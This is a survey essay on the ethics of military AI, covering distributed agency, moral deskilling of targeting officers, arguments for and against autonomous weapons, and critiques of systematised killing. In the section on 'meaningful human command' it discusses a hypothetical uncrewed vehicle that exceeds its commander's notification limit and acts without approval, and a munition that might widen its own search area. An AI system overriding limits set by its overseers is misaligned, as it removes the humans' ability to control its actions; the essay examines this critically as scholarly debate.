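In her policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Bode notes the growing role of AI decision support systems (AI-DSS). These systems make it harder to identify when someone makes a decision. Since a 2024 review of these systems, the Odense group has described agency as distributed between people and machines, meaning that each contributes part of a decision that neither makes alone.

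Suppose software ranks 200 lorries by how likely they are to carry ammunition, and an analyst has an hour to choose targets. At three minutes each, she can examine the top 20. She makes up her own mind about those, but the ranking determines which 20 she sees. The engineers who chose the training data and the commander who allowed only an hour also influence the result, so it would be misleading to say that either the analyst or the machine made the decision.

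The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that grew out of AutoNorms, defines human agency as the capacity to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect how the system is used. This definition covers time in more detail than the 2021 conditions did and applies to many more people. An analyst may fully understand a system's ranking and still lack agency if she isn't given enough time to deliberate.

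If agency is distributed among engineers, officials and commanders, each of them can blame the others when a strike destroys the wrong lorry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition guards against this by requiring at least one person who understands the system and can rightly be held responsible. Distributed agency describes decisions to use force more accurately than a model with one person in the loop, but without a requirement like theirs it does not establish who is responsible for a mistake.

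### What AutoPractices asks people to do

If everyday practice can weaken control, better practice might restore some of it. AutoPractices worked with 49 participants from technical, military, legal and political fields on a toolkit meant to improve practice. They answered surveys, gave interviews or joined workshops, and reviewed the draft toolkit and the 2025 *Map of Practices* that preceded it. The toolkit covers nine stages of a system's life, from before development to review, reuse or retirement.

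The people who commission and design a system should set its purpose and limits at the start. They might decide, for example, that the analyst's software may rank vehicles but never people. That decision is much easier to make before anyone has built a database of people.

Everyone involved, from developers to operators, should have a constant way to exchange information. This is probably the most useful recommendation, because the Patriot's crews had no such channel in 2003. The army knew about the misclassified tracks, and with a working channel the lieutenant would have known too. Crews could also use it to report every false track to the engineers.

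Training should continue throughout a system's life and include policymakers and testers as well as operators. It should teach them how people behave when they work with AI, including how easily they come to rely on it.

The toolkit covers no particular weapon and leaves each institution to turn these practices into its own procedures. One participant described the aim as a framework that many different people could translate into practice. This makes the toolkit easy to adopt, but institutions could easily do so without changing much. The 2021 study argued for firm limits in international law. The AutoPractices team calls its work complementary to such rules, and the two can coexist. But on the group's own theory, a toolkit for using military AI well could also help make that use seem normal.

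Armed forces may find training the easiest practice to accept, since it requires no change to the weapon. Bode and Watts warned in 2021 that training is necessary but "not a panacea", because even an excellent crew may have only a few seconds to decide.

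## The view that soldiers' moral judgement must be protected

An operator who has ten seconds to decide depends on judgement she has already developed. Researchers at PRIO ask where that judgement comes from and whether years of working with AI could weaken it. Reichberg's project *Warring with Machines* therefore focused mainly on people, whom PRIO describes as military personnel throughout the command structure who serve in combat settings with AI-enabled machines. The project drew on virtue ethics, which holds that good conduct in war depends on trained judgement, courage and restraint.

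### Virtue ethics in uniform

Virtue ethics starts with the character a person needs in order to act well, whereas many other moral theories start with whether an action breaks a rule or has the best consequences. Its European form goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and Confucian and Buddhist thinkers developed related ideas. A virtue such as honesty is a settled disposition that people acquire by practice. A child tells the truth at first because a parent insists. With enough practice, and honest people to copy, she comes to see why the truth matters and when and how to tell it. Aristotle called this ability to see what a particular situation requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

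*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story that shows what moral judgement adds to rules. In 2004 Paul Scharre, then a US Army Ranger, was with a sniper team near the Afghan border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six came along the trail with some goats. She was scouting for the Taliban, which in Scharre's view made her a lawful target. The team all knew that shooting her would have been wrong, and nobody suggested it, even when they later discussed why the mission had failed.

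Soldiers face life-and-death dilemmas more often than most people. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019), a review of a book on military virtues, suggests that this is one reason armed forces have made virtue central to their ethics. It argues that virtue can be a better guide in difficult cases than strict rules or a calculation of outcomes.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. Virtue ethicists reply that feelings also help people judge well. Pity can make a soldier see a child scouting for the enemy as a child first, and doubt can stop her from carrying out a wicked order. A robot reprogrammed to commit an atrocity would have no comparable restraint.

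In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning on his screen of an American missile attack, rated at the highest level of confidence. He suspected a fault and rang the radar operators, who had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov's doubt was valuable, but without a second source of information he would only have been guessing.

Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, discuss both decision support and autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons raise a particular problem about courage. On one traditional view, soldiers may kill each other because each is in danger from the other, so an army that sends only robots loses its moral right to kill. Others answer that soldiers who fight for a just cause don't owe the enemy a chance to hurt them, and that we shouldn't romanticise deaths that better equipment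 could prevent. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the martial virtues still matter, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. Soldiers can also need courage when they aren't under fire, as when an analyst has to tell an impatient general that the software has identified the wrong house.

### How a profession could lose its judgement

In 1974 the sociologist Harry Braverman described how managers and machines had taken over the skilled part of craftsmen's work, a process sociologists call deskilling. Vallor (2013) applies the idea to morality in *The Future of Military Virtue*.

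1. People learn to use force well by making such decisions repeatedly, among experienced colleagues who correct them.
2. Automation takes away many of these occasions. Someone who approves or vetoes a machine's choices practises a much narrower set of skills than someone who makes the choices.
3. After some years, a force may have few people left who can make them well.
4. To supervise a decision properly, a person needs expertise in making decisions of the same or a similar kind.
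5. A force may therefore end up with supervisors who have the authority to overrule the machine but lack the skill to know when they should.

The fourth step is open to doubt, since a film critic can recognise a bad film without being able to direct one. But the critic learned to do this by watching thousands of films and arguing about them, and an officer who approves one target after another, with no time to discuss them, cannot learn that way. Vallor's example is a supervisor who must approve the counter-attacks that a cyber-defence system proposes, in a force where people no longer make such decisions. *AI in Cyber Operations* (Reichberg, Syse and colleagues, 2023) examines how such tools affect the character and capacities of cyber teams, for better and for worse.

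Vallor thinks the loss would matter even if civilians came to no more harm. She argues that ideals of military virtue keep soldiers within the moral community, so that enemies can recognise each other as honourable and veterans can return to civilian life. When armed groups abandon these ideals, as in Rwanda and at Srebrenica, survivors live in distrust and fear even after the war ends. Peace researchers therefore have reason to care about soldiers' character after the fighting as well as during it. But people carried out those massacres with ordinary weapons, so the massacres are weak evidence of what automation would do.

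### A targeting officer after five years

Suppose an officer begins her career by developing targets by hand. She builds a case for targeting a man, and a senior analyst asks how she knows that the gathering at his house was a meeting and not a funeral. Sometimes she learns afterwards that she was wrong. Then her unit introduces software that nominates people as targets, and her job becomes approving or rejecting its nominations.

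The figures below are invented, on the assumption that she never rejects a nomination she should have approved. The 160 bad nominations include cases where the software identifies the wrong man and cases where it identifies the right man but he is at a funeral.

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations she reviews | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Nominations she should reject | 160 | 160 |
| Bad nominations she rejects | 120 | 40 |
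| Bad nominations she approves | 40 | 120 |
| Agreement with the software | 98.5% | 99.5% |

Her mistakes have tripled, but her superiors see only that she agrees with the software more often, and both they and she may conclude that the software has improved. She seldom learns about the mistakes she missed, because a damage assessment can confirm that a missile hit the right house without revealing that the man inside was a baker. When she retires, she is replaced by someone who has never developed a target by hand and can't tell that standards have fallen.

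Automation bias could produce the same figures. In that case the officer still has her skill but has stopped using it, and more time or a warning might prompt her to use it again. If she has lost the skill, more time won't help much, and she needs to practise again.

The example also mixes two kinds of skill. Noticing that the target is the wrong man is mostly a matter of fact, and better software might make up for an officer who has become worse at it. The officer needs moral skill to recognise that a funeral is a reason to wait, and Vallor is concerned about the loss of that skill.

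She doubts that ethics courses can replace practice, and suspects that simulators lack the moral gravity of real decisions. She would prefer to automate only where people consistently make intolerable mistakes, and elsewhere to use AI to support soldiers' judgement. For instance, software could point out the signs of a funeral, or compare the officer's pattern of approvals with the military's professed standards.

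### Hovd's criticism

Sigurd Hovd wrote his doctoral thesis at PRIO while Vallor was an external member of *Warring with Machines*. He finds the idea of deskilling useful but thinks she looks for it in the wrong place.

Hovd argues that Vallor treats military virtue as something separate from ordinary virtue, which only war can teach. He objects that most soldiers see too little combat to learn it that way, and that civilians see none, so it would be hard to justify letting a parliament judge its army. Hovd thinks that military courage is ordinary courage in a particular setting, and that decent people can apply the character they already have to a new task. His criticism is a little unfair to Vallor's 2013 paper, which allows for practice in similar decisions. It better fits a later passage, where she says that military virtues cannot be acquired in a classroom or simulator.

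Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in what became known as the My Lai massacre. Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the advancing troops and fleeing civilians to protect them. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a disciplined family that denounced the racism around it, and to his years in the scouts and the Episcopal church. One life can't show which of these influences mattered, and some of the killers had presumably been scouts and churchgoers too. But Thompson's story makes it hard to believe that he learned moral judgement only from combat.

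Even so, good character alone does not enable a targeting officer to recognise a funeral on drone video. Hovd accepts that people may need new practical skills, but denies that they lose their sense of right and wrong without them.

His own account starts with the institution. The American basketball league widened the lane in front of the basket in 1951 and 1964, which reduced the advantage of its tallest stars. They were as skilled as before, but their skills suited the new game less well. AI could change the military "game" in a similar way, chiefly by letting a force attack on a much larger scale.

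Hovd thinks this has arguably already happened with American drones. Harold Koh, the Obama administration's legal adviser, defended drone strikes partly by arguing that the United States had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this leaves out scale. Many strikes over several years, with armed aircraft always overhead, can terrorise a population even if each strike looks proportionate. An operator who judges one strike at a time can't see this, so Hovd expects deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

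On this view, moving moral knowledge from soldiers to equipment and procedures causes few problems, provided that the institution keeps it. If the software reliably flags funerals, the officer's loss of that knowledge may not matter. But somebody still has to notice when the software stops working, or when the enemy starts to hold meetings that look like funerals.

Hovd's account seems more useful than Vallor's for deciding what to reform, since a ministry can change procedures faster than it can change people's character. But "deskilling" is an odd word for part of what he describes, because leaders who have never had to judge attacks on such a scale haven't lost the skill of doing so.

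### What the person is for

PRIO's later work deals more directly with planning and procurement. Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* that using AI ethically brings military advantage, for example through alliances and better cooperation with private firms. This argument may persuade a general, but it gives her no reason to use AI ethically when unethical use would be more effective.

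The current project on ethical risk management puts less emphasis on the soldier's character. PRIO says that it considers the entire targeting process and the complete lifecycle of the AI tools used in it. Its co-leader Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that most policies rely on "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" to reduce risk, although people can exert such control in several ways. According to PRIO (2025), she wants policymakers to state three things:

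- the purpose, or why they want a person involved;
- the type, or what kind of involvement they want;
- the target, which here means what exactly the policy governs, and not what the weapon strikes.

The table applies these distinctions to the software that nominates people. The four purposes come from the wider debate, and the designs are only illustrations.

| Purpose | Type of involvement | What the policy governs | What the design needs |
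|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | An analyst checks nominations against another source | Identification of the person | Independent evidence, and tests of whether the check helps |
| Someone to answer for the outcome | A named commander authorises the software and its settings | The decision to use it in a given area | Known error rates, good records and the power to refuse |
| Recognition of the person attacked | Someone considers each man before the strike | Every attack on a person | Current information about him, and no approval in batches |
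| Judgement that stays in practice | The officer records her view before she sees the software's | The unit's routine over years | Feedback on outcomes, and more time |

These purposes can conflict. If tests showed that the officer's review added more mistakes than it removed, a force that wanted only accuracy should drop or redesign the review. Someone who thinks every target is owed a person's attention would keep it anyway. States can agree on the words "human control" without noticing that they disagree about its purpose.

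Keeping officers in practice can also conflict with accuracy. If the software makes fewer mistakes than they do, letting them decide alone means some civilians die so that officers can keep their skills. The routine in the last row avoids most of this problem if the force attacks only when both the officer and the software approve. The main drawbacks are then delay and some missed military targets, which may go on to kill people.

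*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by Davidovic and the legal scholar Mitt Regan, argues, like the Odense group, that earlier exchanges with machines shape a person's final decision. The paper calls for tests of how people and machines work together, so that operators learn to trust a system only as far as its performance in that setting justifies. It also favours gradual deployment, comparing it to how hospitals give trainee doctors more freedom as they gain experience. Vallor worries that young officers might lose this kind of apprenticeship as machines are given it.

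Davidovic (2026), in the preprint *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?: Relocating Initiative and Interpretation*, examines agents built on large language models, which armed forces are integrating into intelligence analysis and battlefield management. A post with the same main title by BABL AI, the firm where Davidovic is chief ethics officer, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An officer who reviews nominations at least knows what question the software is answering, but if an agent also chooses the questions, her review may come too late to matter much.

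Davidovic's distinctions make disagreements visible, but they don't settle which purpose should take priority. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) criticises a 2025 work of hers, among others, for using the word "AI" in a diffuse and imprecise way.

### Whether anyone can regulate character

Inspectors can't certify a lieutenant's wisdom the way a lawyer can check whether a munition has a time limit. Some people conclude that rules will matter more than virtue as armed forces automate, because machines can follow rules but can't have virtues.

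Defenders of the PRIO approach can answer that a state can protect the conditions in which character develops without measuring character itself. A rule can require officers to develop some targets by hand, limit how many nominations they review in an hour, or require the force to tell them the results of their decisions. A force can also test part of the skill directly by adding known bad nominations to the queue and counting how many an officer catches. This works best for mistaken identity. In the funeral case, experienced officers may disagree about the right answer, so testers would also have to ask the officer for her reasons.

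A list of virtues can also be dangerous, because most military lists include loyalty and discipline, which can help soldiers carry out a massacre as well as prevent one. Virtue ethicists answer that these traits count as virtues only when practical wisdom directs them. Hovd adopts the idea, from Reichberg's study of Thomas Aquinas, that a soldier's obedience is never blind, because she must consider whether an order serves the common good. This standard is hard for a private to meet under fire, and armies don't always welcome soldiers who apply it.

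### Crimes by people with full control

The soldiers at My Lai used their own judgement, not a machine's, when they aimed and fired their weapons, and they killed hundreds of people. If practice at making such judgements in war can lead to this, it seems odd to worry that automation will give soldiers less practice.

Vallor argues that the moral skill people gain through practice is necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since someone may know what is right and fail to do it. She also argues that catastrophe becomes much more likely if nobody in the chain of command has this skill. Thompson's intervention at My Lai shows what one person who has it can do, but he arrived after the killing had begun, and most of the victims died. My Lai is therefore good evidence that armies need people who will intervene, though it does little to show that combat produces them.

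Combat can also damage character. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, treats moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that can follow from killing, as a form of character deterioration, and asks whether armed forces should therefore replace soldiers with machines. This risk to character weakens the case for preserving every occasion for soldiers to use force, but does less to weaken the case for having them practise the decisions that precede it, such as questioning evidence or calling off an attack.

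### How strong the evidence is

The case for moral deskilling rests mostly on philosophical argument and on comparisons with other occupations. Vallor says that whether a given technology causes deskilling is an empirical question, and notes that computers have taught many workers new skills. She also accepts that an army can discourage moral reasoning without computers, by making officers follow checklists. The HMI project's *TWCF Project Description*, from the Australian National University, says that in other fields automating a task reduces people's skill at it, but leaves open whether the same is true of moral judgement. In Hovd's drone example, leaders give a poor justification, but they might have done so without drones.

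A force could test the claim by giving old cases, with the software's answers hidden, to its officers who have reviewed nominations for years and to others who still develop targets by hand. If the reviewers did worse, automation bias could not be the reason, because they would have no output to defer to. The two groups might have differed from the start, so it would be better to test the same officers every year from the day the software arrives.

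Supporters can reasonably object to waiting for the results, because the officers who could teach the skill may have retired by then. This is a good argument for simple precautions, such as asking an officer for her own view before she sees the machine's recommendation. It is a weaker argument for keeping people in charge of decisions that software demonstrably makes better, because doing so could lead to civilian deaths.

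## The view that autonomy can spare lives

If software makes better decisions about force than soldiers do, a rule that a person must always decide may get civilians killed. Some engineers and philosophers therefore reject any fixed requirement of human control. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army partly funded, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects machines to behave better in war than soldiers do, though not perfectly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls his case by far the most compelling of its kind and says that most supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons ignore the possible moral gains.

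### Soldiers as they are

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. The troops had received ethics training, so Arkin doubts that more training and more law will be enough.

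A machine has no need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, because waiting could get him killed. A robot could wait until the driver gets out, and if the driver turned out to be a bomber, the army would lose some equipment. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. He adds that machines can combine data from many sensors quickly and need not share the human tendency to distort new evidence to fit expectations. He thinks this tendency contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655.

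Arkin's claim is limited. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations in wars between states. In 2013 he supported a moratorium and said he would not oppose a ban if international society wanted one. He objects, though, to banning the weapons before anyone has found out whether they would protect civilians better.

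### The risk to soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser starts from the safety of soldiers. His "principle of unnecessary risk", which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, holds that someone who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal must not expose her to lethal risk if a safer method would work as well, provided that the safer method isn't unjust and doesn't make the world worse. In 2010 Strawser used the principle to argue that a force fighting a just war must replace crewed aircraft with remotely piloted drones wherever the drones are as capable. He did not extend it to autonomous weapon systems (AWS), because he thought the objections to them overrode it.

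Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, that a state should spare its soldiers psychological and moral risks as well as physical ones. A drone pilot in Nevada is in almost no physical danger, but she may suffer trauma, and she may be to blame for a wrongful death. With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), much of the blame for mistakes would move to designers, companies and regulators, who would share it. He argues that this is better even if the total amount of blame stays the same, just as it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100. On his argument, an AWS only has to match the average record of weapons that people control, such as drones.

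Riesen is right that a pilot's distress matters, but spreading responsibility could make people careless when they decide how much testing is enough or where to launch. He replies that sharing responsibility can't make a machine careless, but the machine's behaviour depends on those decisions.

The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. Olsthoorn cites the ethicist Martin Cook's remark that bombing from a lower altitude would have been more precise but more dangerous for the crews. Olsthoorn thinks unmanned aircraft may remove this trade-off, because they can fly low and slowly without endangering a crew. If they also harm fewer civilians, sending a crewed aircraft instead would serve only to prove the pilot's courage.

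That argument is convincing, but it favours unmanned aircraft in general, including remotely controlled ones. The same is true of much of Arkin's case. A remotely controlled robot at the checkpoint could wait just as long, since its operator is somewhere safe. The advantages specific to autonomy are that the machine can't get angry or tired, reacts faster than a person, and can work without a radio link.

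### What has to be true

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that robots may make wars less bad if they reduce crimes in war. This humanitarian claim can be used as an argument against a fixed requirement of human control.

1. In attacks of a certain kind, a machine would make fewer wrongful attacks than the people it would replace.
2. A rule that a person must approve each attack prevents the force from using the machine, or makes it work less well.
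3. So the rule costs innocent lives in attacks of that kind, and states should not impose it there.

Defenders concentrate on the first premise, but the second needs just as much support. If a person can only approve or veto what the machine proposes, she can prevent some wrongful attacks but can't add any. Requiring her approval can still lead to deaths indirectly. A bus may pull up beside the target while she deliberates, or the enemy may jam the link, so that the force shells the area instead. Asaro's proposal that a person should decide with the software's help is therefore the main rival to autonomy. To refute it, defenders have to show that a person and software together fail under particular conditions, and evidence that soldiers behave badly on their own doesn't show this.

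The first premise requires a fair human baseline, and the Iraq survey is a poor one. It covered blows and damaged property more than killings, and its subjects were troops in a counterinsurgency, which Arkin says is not where his machines would be used first. A loitering munition would often replace an artillery crew or a drone pilot rather than such troops. Arkin also lists unclear orders and pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. Those come from superiors, who would still be human, and a commander under such pressure could give a machine a very broad target profile. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians dispute that figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, their reluctance sometimes spares people, and a machine wouldn't have it.

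The machine must also perform well in battle. In 2010 Arkin listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that engineers had yet to solve. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but it may still not show whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a shopkeeper guarding his shop.

The enemy will also adapt. If a munition does not strike when it detects raised hands or a bus, enemy soldiers have a reason to fake a surrender or park beside buses. The force using the munition may respond by loosening these limits, and so lose the restraint that justified using it. People fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one munition will probably work on every copy until engineers change the software.

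Finally, a weapon with a lower error rate saves nobody if its users launch enough additional attacks to offset the improvement. Olsthoorn notes that armed forces can use drones where crewed aircraft are out of the question, as for targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. Without drones, those attacks might not have happened. Riesen answers a related worry, that safer wars are easier to start, by pointing out that it applies to every technology that protects soldiers, and he wants evidence that AWS would be different. But the problem can arise even if AWS are no different. If drones led to more attacks, that is some reason to expect the same of AWS, and anyone who claims that AWS will save lives has to take it into account.

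### Jamming, speed and enemies who ignore the rules

The military case for autonomy rests partly on conditions in which human approval fails. For example, an enemy can make a remotely controlled weapon useless by jamming its radio link. One remedy is "last-mile targeting", which *Stop Saying “AI”* discusses separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. A pilot might pick out a vehicle, for instance, and the software completes the dive after the link fails. Jamming is a good reason to allow this, because a person has still chosen the target. It is a weaker reason to let a munition choose its own targets. A force does need such a munition to hunt for targets deep inside jammed territory, but nobody can then correct the munition's mistakes.

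Speed is a strong reason for autonomy in missile defence, as many critics of AWS accept. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, would allow full autonomy for some defensive systems that attack only objects. They would restrict it for lethal AWS and for any that could seriously endanger peace. It is harder to justify the broader claim that whoever decides faster wins, and that requiring human approval therefore gives up an advantage in every setting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the hope that faster decisions would shorten wars, but says they could just as easily escalate them.

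Another military argument is that strict rules bind only those who obey them. Arkin thinks a ban would be unenforceable, and cites Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, also defend AWS but reject the argument that others will build them anyway. They point to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, in which many states gave up anti-personnel mines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which makes the example less reassuring. A state that expects to face AWS may reasonably want some of its own. But its duties to civilians under international humanitarian law (IHL) don't lapse when the enemy breaks the rules, so this argument can't excuse using a weapon carelessly.

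### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", which they think fits autonomous machines better. They take the term from "mission command", a practice dating back to the Prussian army in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. Under meaningful human command, the subordinate may be a machine. People set the intent and limits but don't supervise each act. Devitt had used the term in 2023 for instructions given to a system in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future care.

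Hepworth and colleagues use an example about medical transport rather than weapons. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital along a partly covered route. The vehicle must notify her, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle takes it even though its message to her doesn't get through. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues regard the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate.

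For an ambulance that seems right. The equivalent for a weapon might be a munition that loses its link and searches beyond its assigned area because the commander's aim was to destroy the lorries. If it hit a bus instead, her approval afterwards wouldn't help the people inside. A weapon therefore must not be able to relax its own limits. But Boulanin and colleagues already count fixed limits on target, area and time as human control. Hepworth and colleagues define control more narrowly, as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, which makes control look less compatible with autonomy than it needs to be.

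They admit that machines fit mission command imperfectly. Most of the Western doctrines they compare require mutual trust, which they say doesn't apply to machines, and they say shared understanding applies only in part. They also leave open how anyone would verify that a machine responds to context as a trained soldier would. They argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. But the person who decided to deploy it may not have understood what it could do, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that someone did.

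### What a test can establish

Simpson and Müller base their defence of autonomous weapons systems (AWS) on whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not on the total number of lives saved. They borrow engineering's idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system must be given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If a bridge meets the proper standard and then collapses in a flood that engineers expect once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug is safe enough, so regulators have to look at many patients. Simpson and Müller think that some AWS will meet a fair standard, and that governments have a duty to regulate their design and manufacture.

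Evidence of this kind is much harder to get for weapons. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people attack wrongly in 1 per cent of engagements. A machine would have to complete about 300 realistic trials without a wrongful attack before testers could be 95 per cent confident that it does better. If it makes half as many mistakes as people, a direct comparison would need roughly 4,700 engagements by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trials would have to include the enemy's tricks, and testers might have to start again after a software update. Records from real wars are a poor substitute, because the force that attacked often doesn't know who was in the building it hit.

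Testers can reach these numbers for a narrow task such as recognising a warship on a sensor recording, because they can replay thousands of recordings. The numbers are much harder to reach for a munition that looks for fighters in a town. The humanitarian case for autonomy is therefore easiest to establish where few civilians are at risk.

The dignity argument doesn't depend on error rates, so a good test result wouldn't answer it either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, accordingly measures principled opposition to lethal autonomy separately from opposition based on expected consequences. Riesen responds to the dignity argument by saying that autonomous weapons are not agents and only carry out judgements that people made in advance. That may be true of a judgement about what counts as surrender, but nobody can judge a particular man before the weapon has found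 him.

### Accurate strikes on the wrong people

Suppose an analyst mistakes a pharmacist for a bomb-maker because the pharmacist buys chemicals in bulk. A commander gives a munition the pharmacist's address and description. It finds the house, waits until his children have left and kills only him. The munition has done everything that Arkin hopes for, and it would score perfectly on a test that compared its strikes with its orders. But the pharmacist is dead because of a mistake made during target development, before anyone launched the munition.

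A machine that could refuse orders might prevent some of these deaths, but Arkin says armed forces may be reluctant to allow this. Such a machine could also check only what its sensors detect, and no sensor over the house would reveal why the man bought the chemicals. Claims about the accuracy of an AWS concern how it carries out an attack, but the choice of whom to attack depends on intelligence and on the goals of the war.

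The peace scholar David Cortright made a broader version of this point about drones in *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012). Although he does not object to keeping soldiers safe, he worries that enthusiasm for an effective weapon makes people less interested in whether its missions are moral, and that cheaper and less risky attacks weaken the restraints on resorting to force. He believes that just war doctrine, honestly applied, would rule out most wars that political leaders call just.

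## The view that the problem is war itself, not missing control

Cortright would allow the few wars that meet the standards of just war doctrine. Antimilitarists doubt that states can be trusted even with that exception. They object that a campaign for human control accepts the killing and disputes only how it is done. An army could meet the campaign's demand by having a person approve every target and still be fighting a war it should never have started.

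1. A rule on human control settles who approves an attack, and with how much time and information.
2. A state that follows the rule can call its attacks responsible.
3. This makes it easier for the state to keep fighting and to buy more weapons.
4. So people who want peace should oppose the wars and the arms programmes instead of helping to make them orderly.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which traces its origins to a women's peace congress in 1915, is the best-known feminist organisation in this tradition. Feminist critics also ask how ideas about gender shape categories such as "military-age male", which makes a man suspect because of his sex and age, whatever he has done. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argues more generally that a weapon can hit exactly what its users aimed at even when the person was wrongly classified as a target. The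 pharmacist whom an analyst mistook for a bomb-maker is an example. In her chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman proposes expanding the frame of meaningful human control "from Military Operations to Democratic Governance". Control in this wider sense would include citizens' control over whether their country fights.

### Killing as a system

Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger or fear. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, replies that people have also committed some of the worst atrocities coldly and methodically. In the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener cleared the country in drives organised like a shooting party and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, relied on the "body count"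 of dead enemies, which rewarded units for killing as many suspects as possible. Almost anyone in loose Vietnamese clothing could be treated as a suspect. In both wars, people made these decisions and fired the weapons.

Renic and Schwarz explain how such systems weaken restraint with three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973.

- Authorisation: a superior orders or tacitly approves the violence, so subordinates stop judging it for themselves. Software that seems neutral and better informed than its users can have a similar effect, through automation bias.
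- Routinisation: the organisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, which leaves fewer moments at which anyone would raise a moral question.
- Dehumanisation: the killers stop seeing the victims as people. An American intelligence source said that a man hunted by drones was "just a 'selector' to an analyst".

Renic and Schwarz partly share the dignity objection, since they too hold that a machine can't weigh a person's moral worth. But their critique also applies to attacks that the dignity objection doesn't rule out. Suppose a headquarters wants fifty names a day, and analysts read every file and think seriously about whether each man should die. Someone has recognised that a life is at stake, as the dignity objection requires. Kelman's three processes could still operate, because the headquarters has approved the killing in advance, the quota has made it routine, and the files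 contain only what a database records about each man.

Schwarz applies the critique to decision support in an interview, Tank's *Elke Schwarz*. She accepts that Israeli systems such as Lavender and Where's Daddy are not autonomous weapons, but says that they "marginalise human agency" and favour speed and scale, which erodes moral restraint. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons by saying that they only carry out targeting rules that people have written, but the critics object to those rules and to the organisation that applies them. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) responds to an article by Heller. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's ideas to explain the risks of moral deskilling.

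The most relevant evidence comes from the American drone programme. Officials at first justified the strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but Renic and Schwarz report that standards fell as the killing became routine. They note that dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of drone crews describe psychological strain and intimacy with the people they watched. So the programme is better evidence that systematic killing erodes restraint in those who plan it than in those who carry it out. This fits Hovd's suspicion that deskilling affects leaders most.

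The historical cases are weaker evidence, because Renic and Schwarz chose them for having gone badly. Military routine, including classification, can also protect people, as a list of hospitals that nobody may strike does. Renic and Schwarz accept this and object only to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and optimisation for killing become paramount. It is hard to say in advance how close a particular targeting system comes to this, though a quota for deaths is surely a bad sign.

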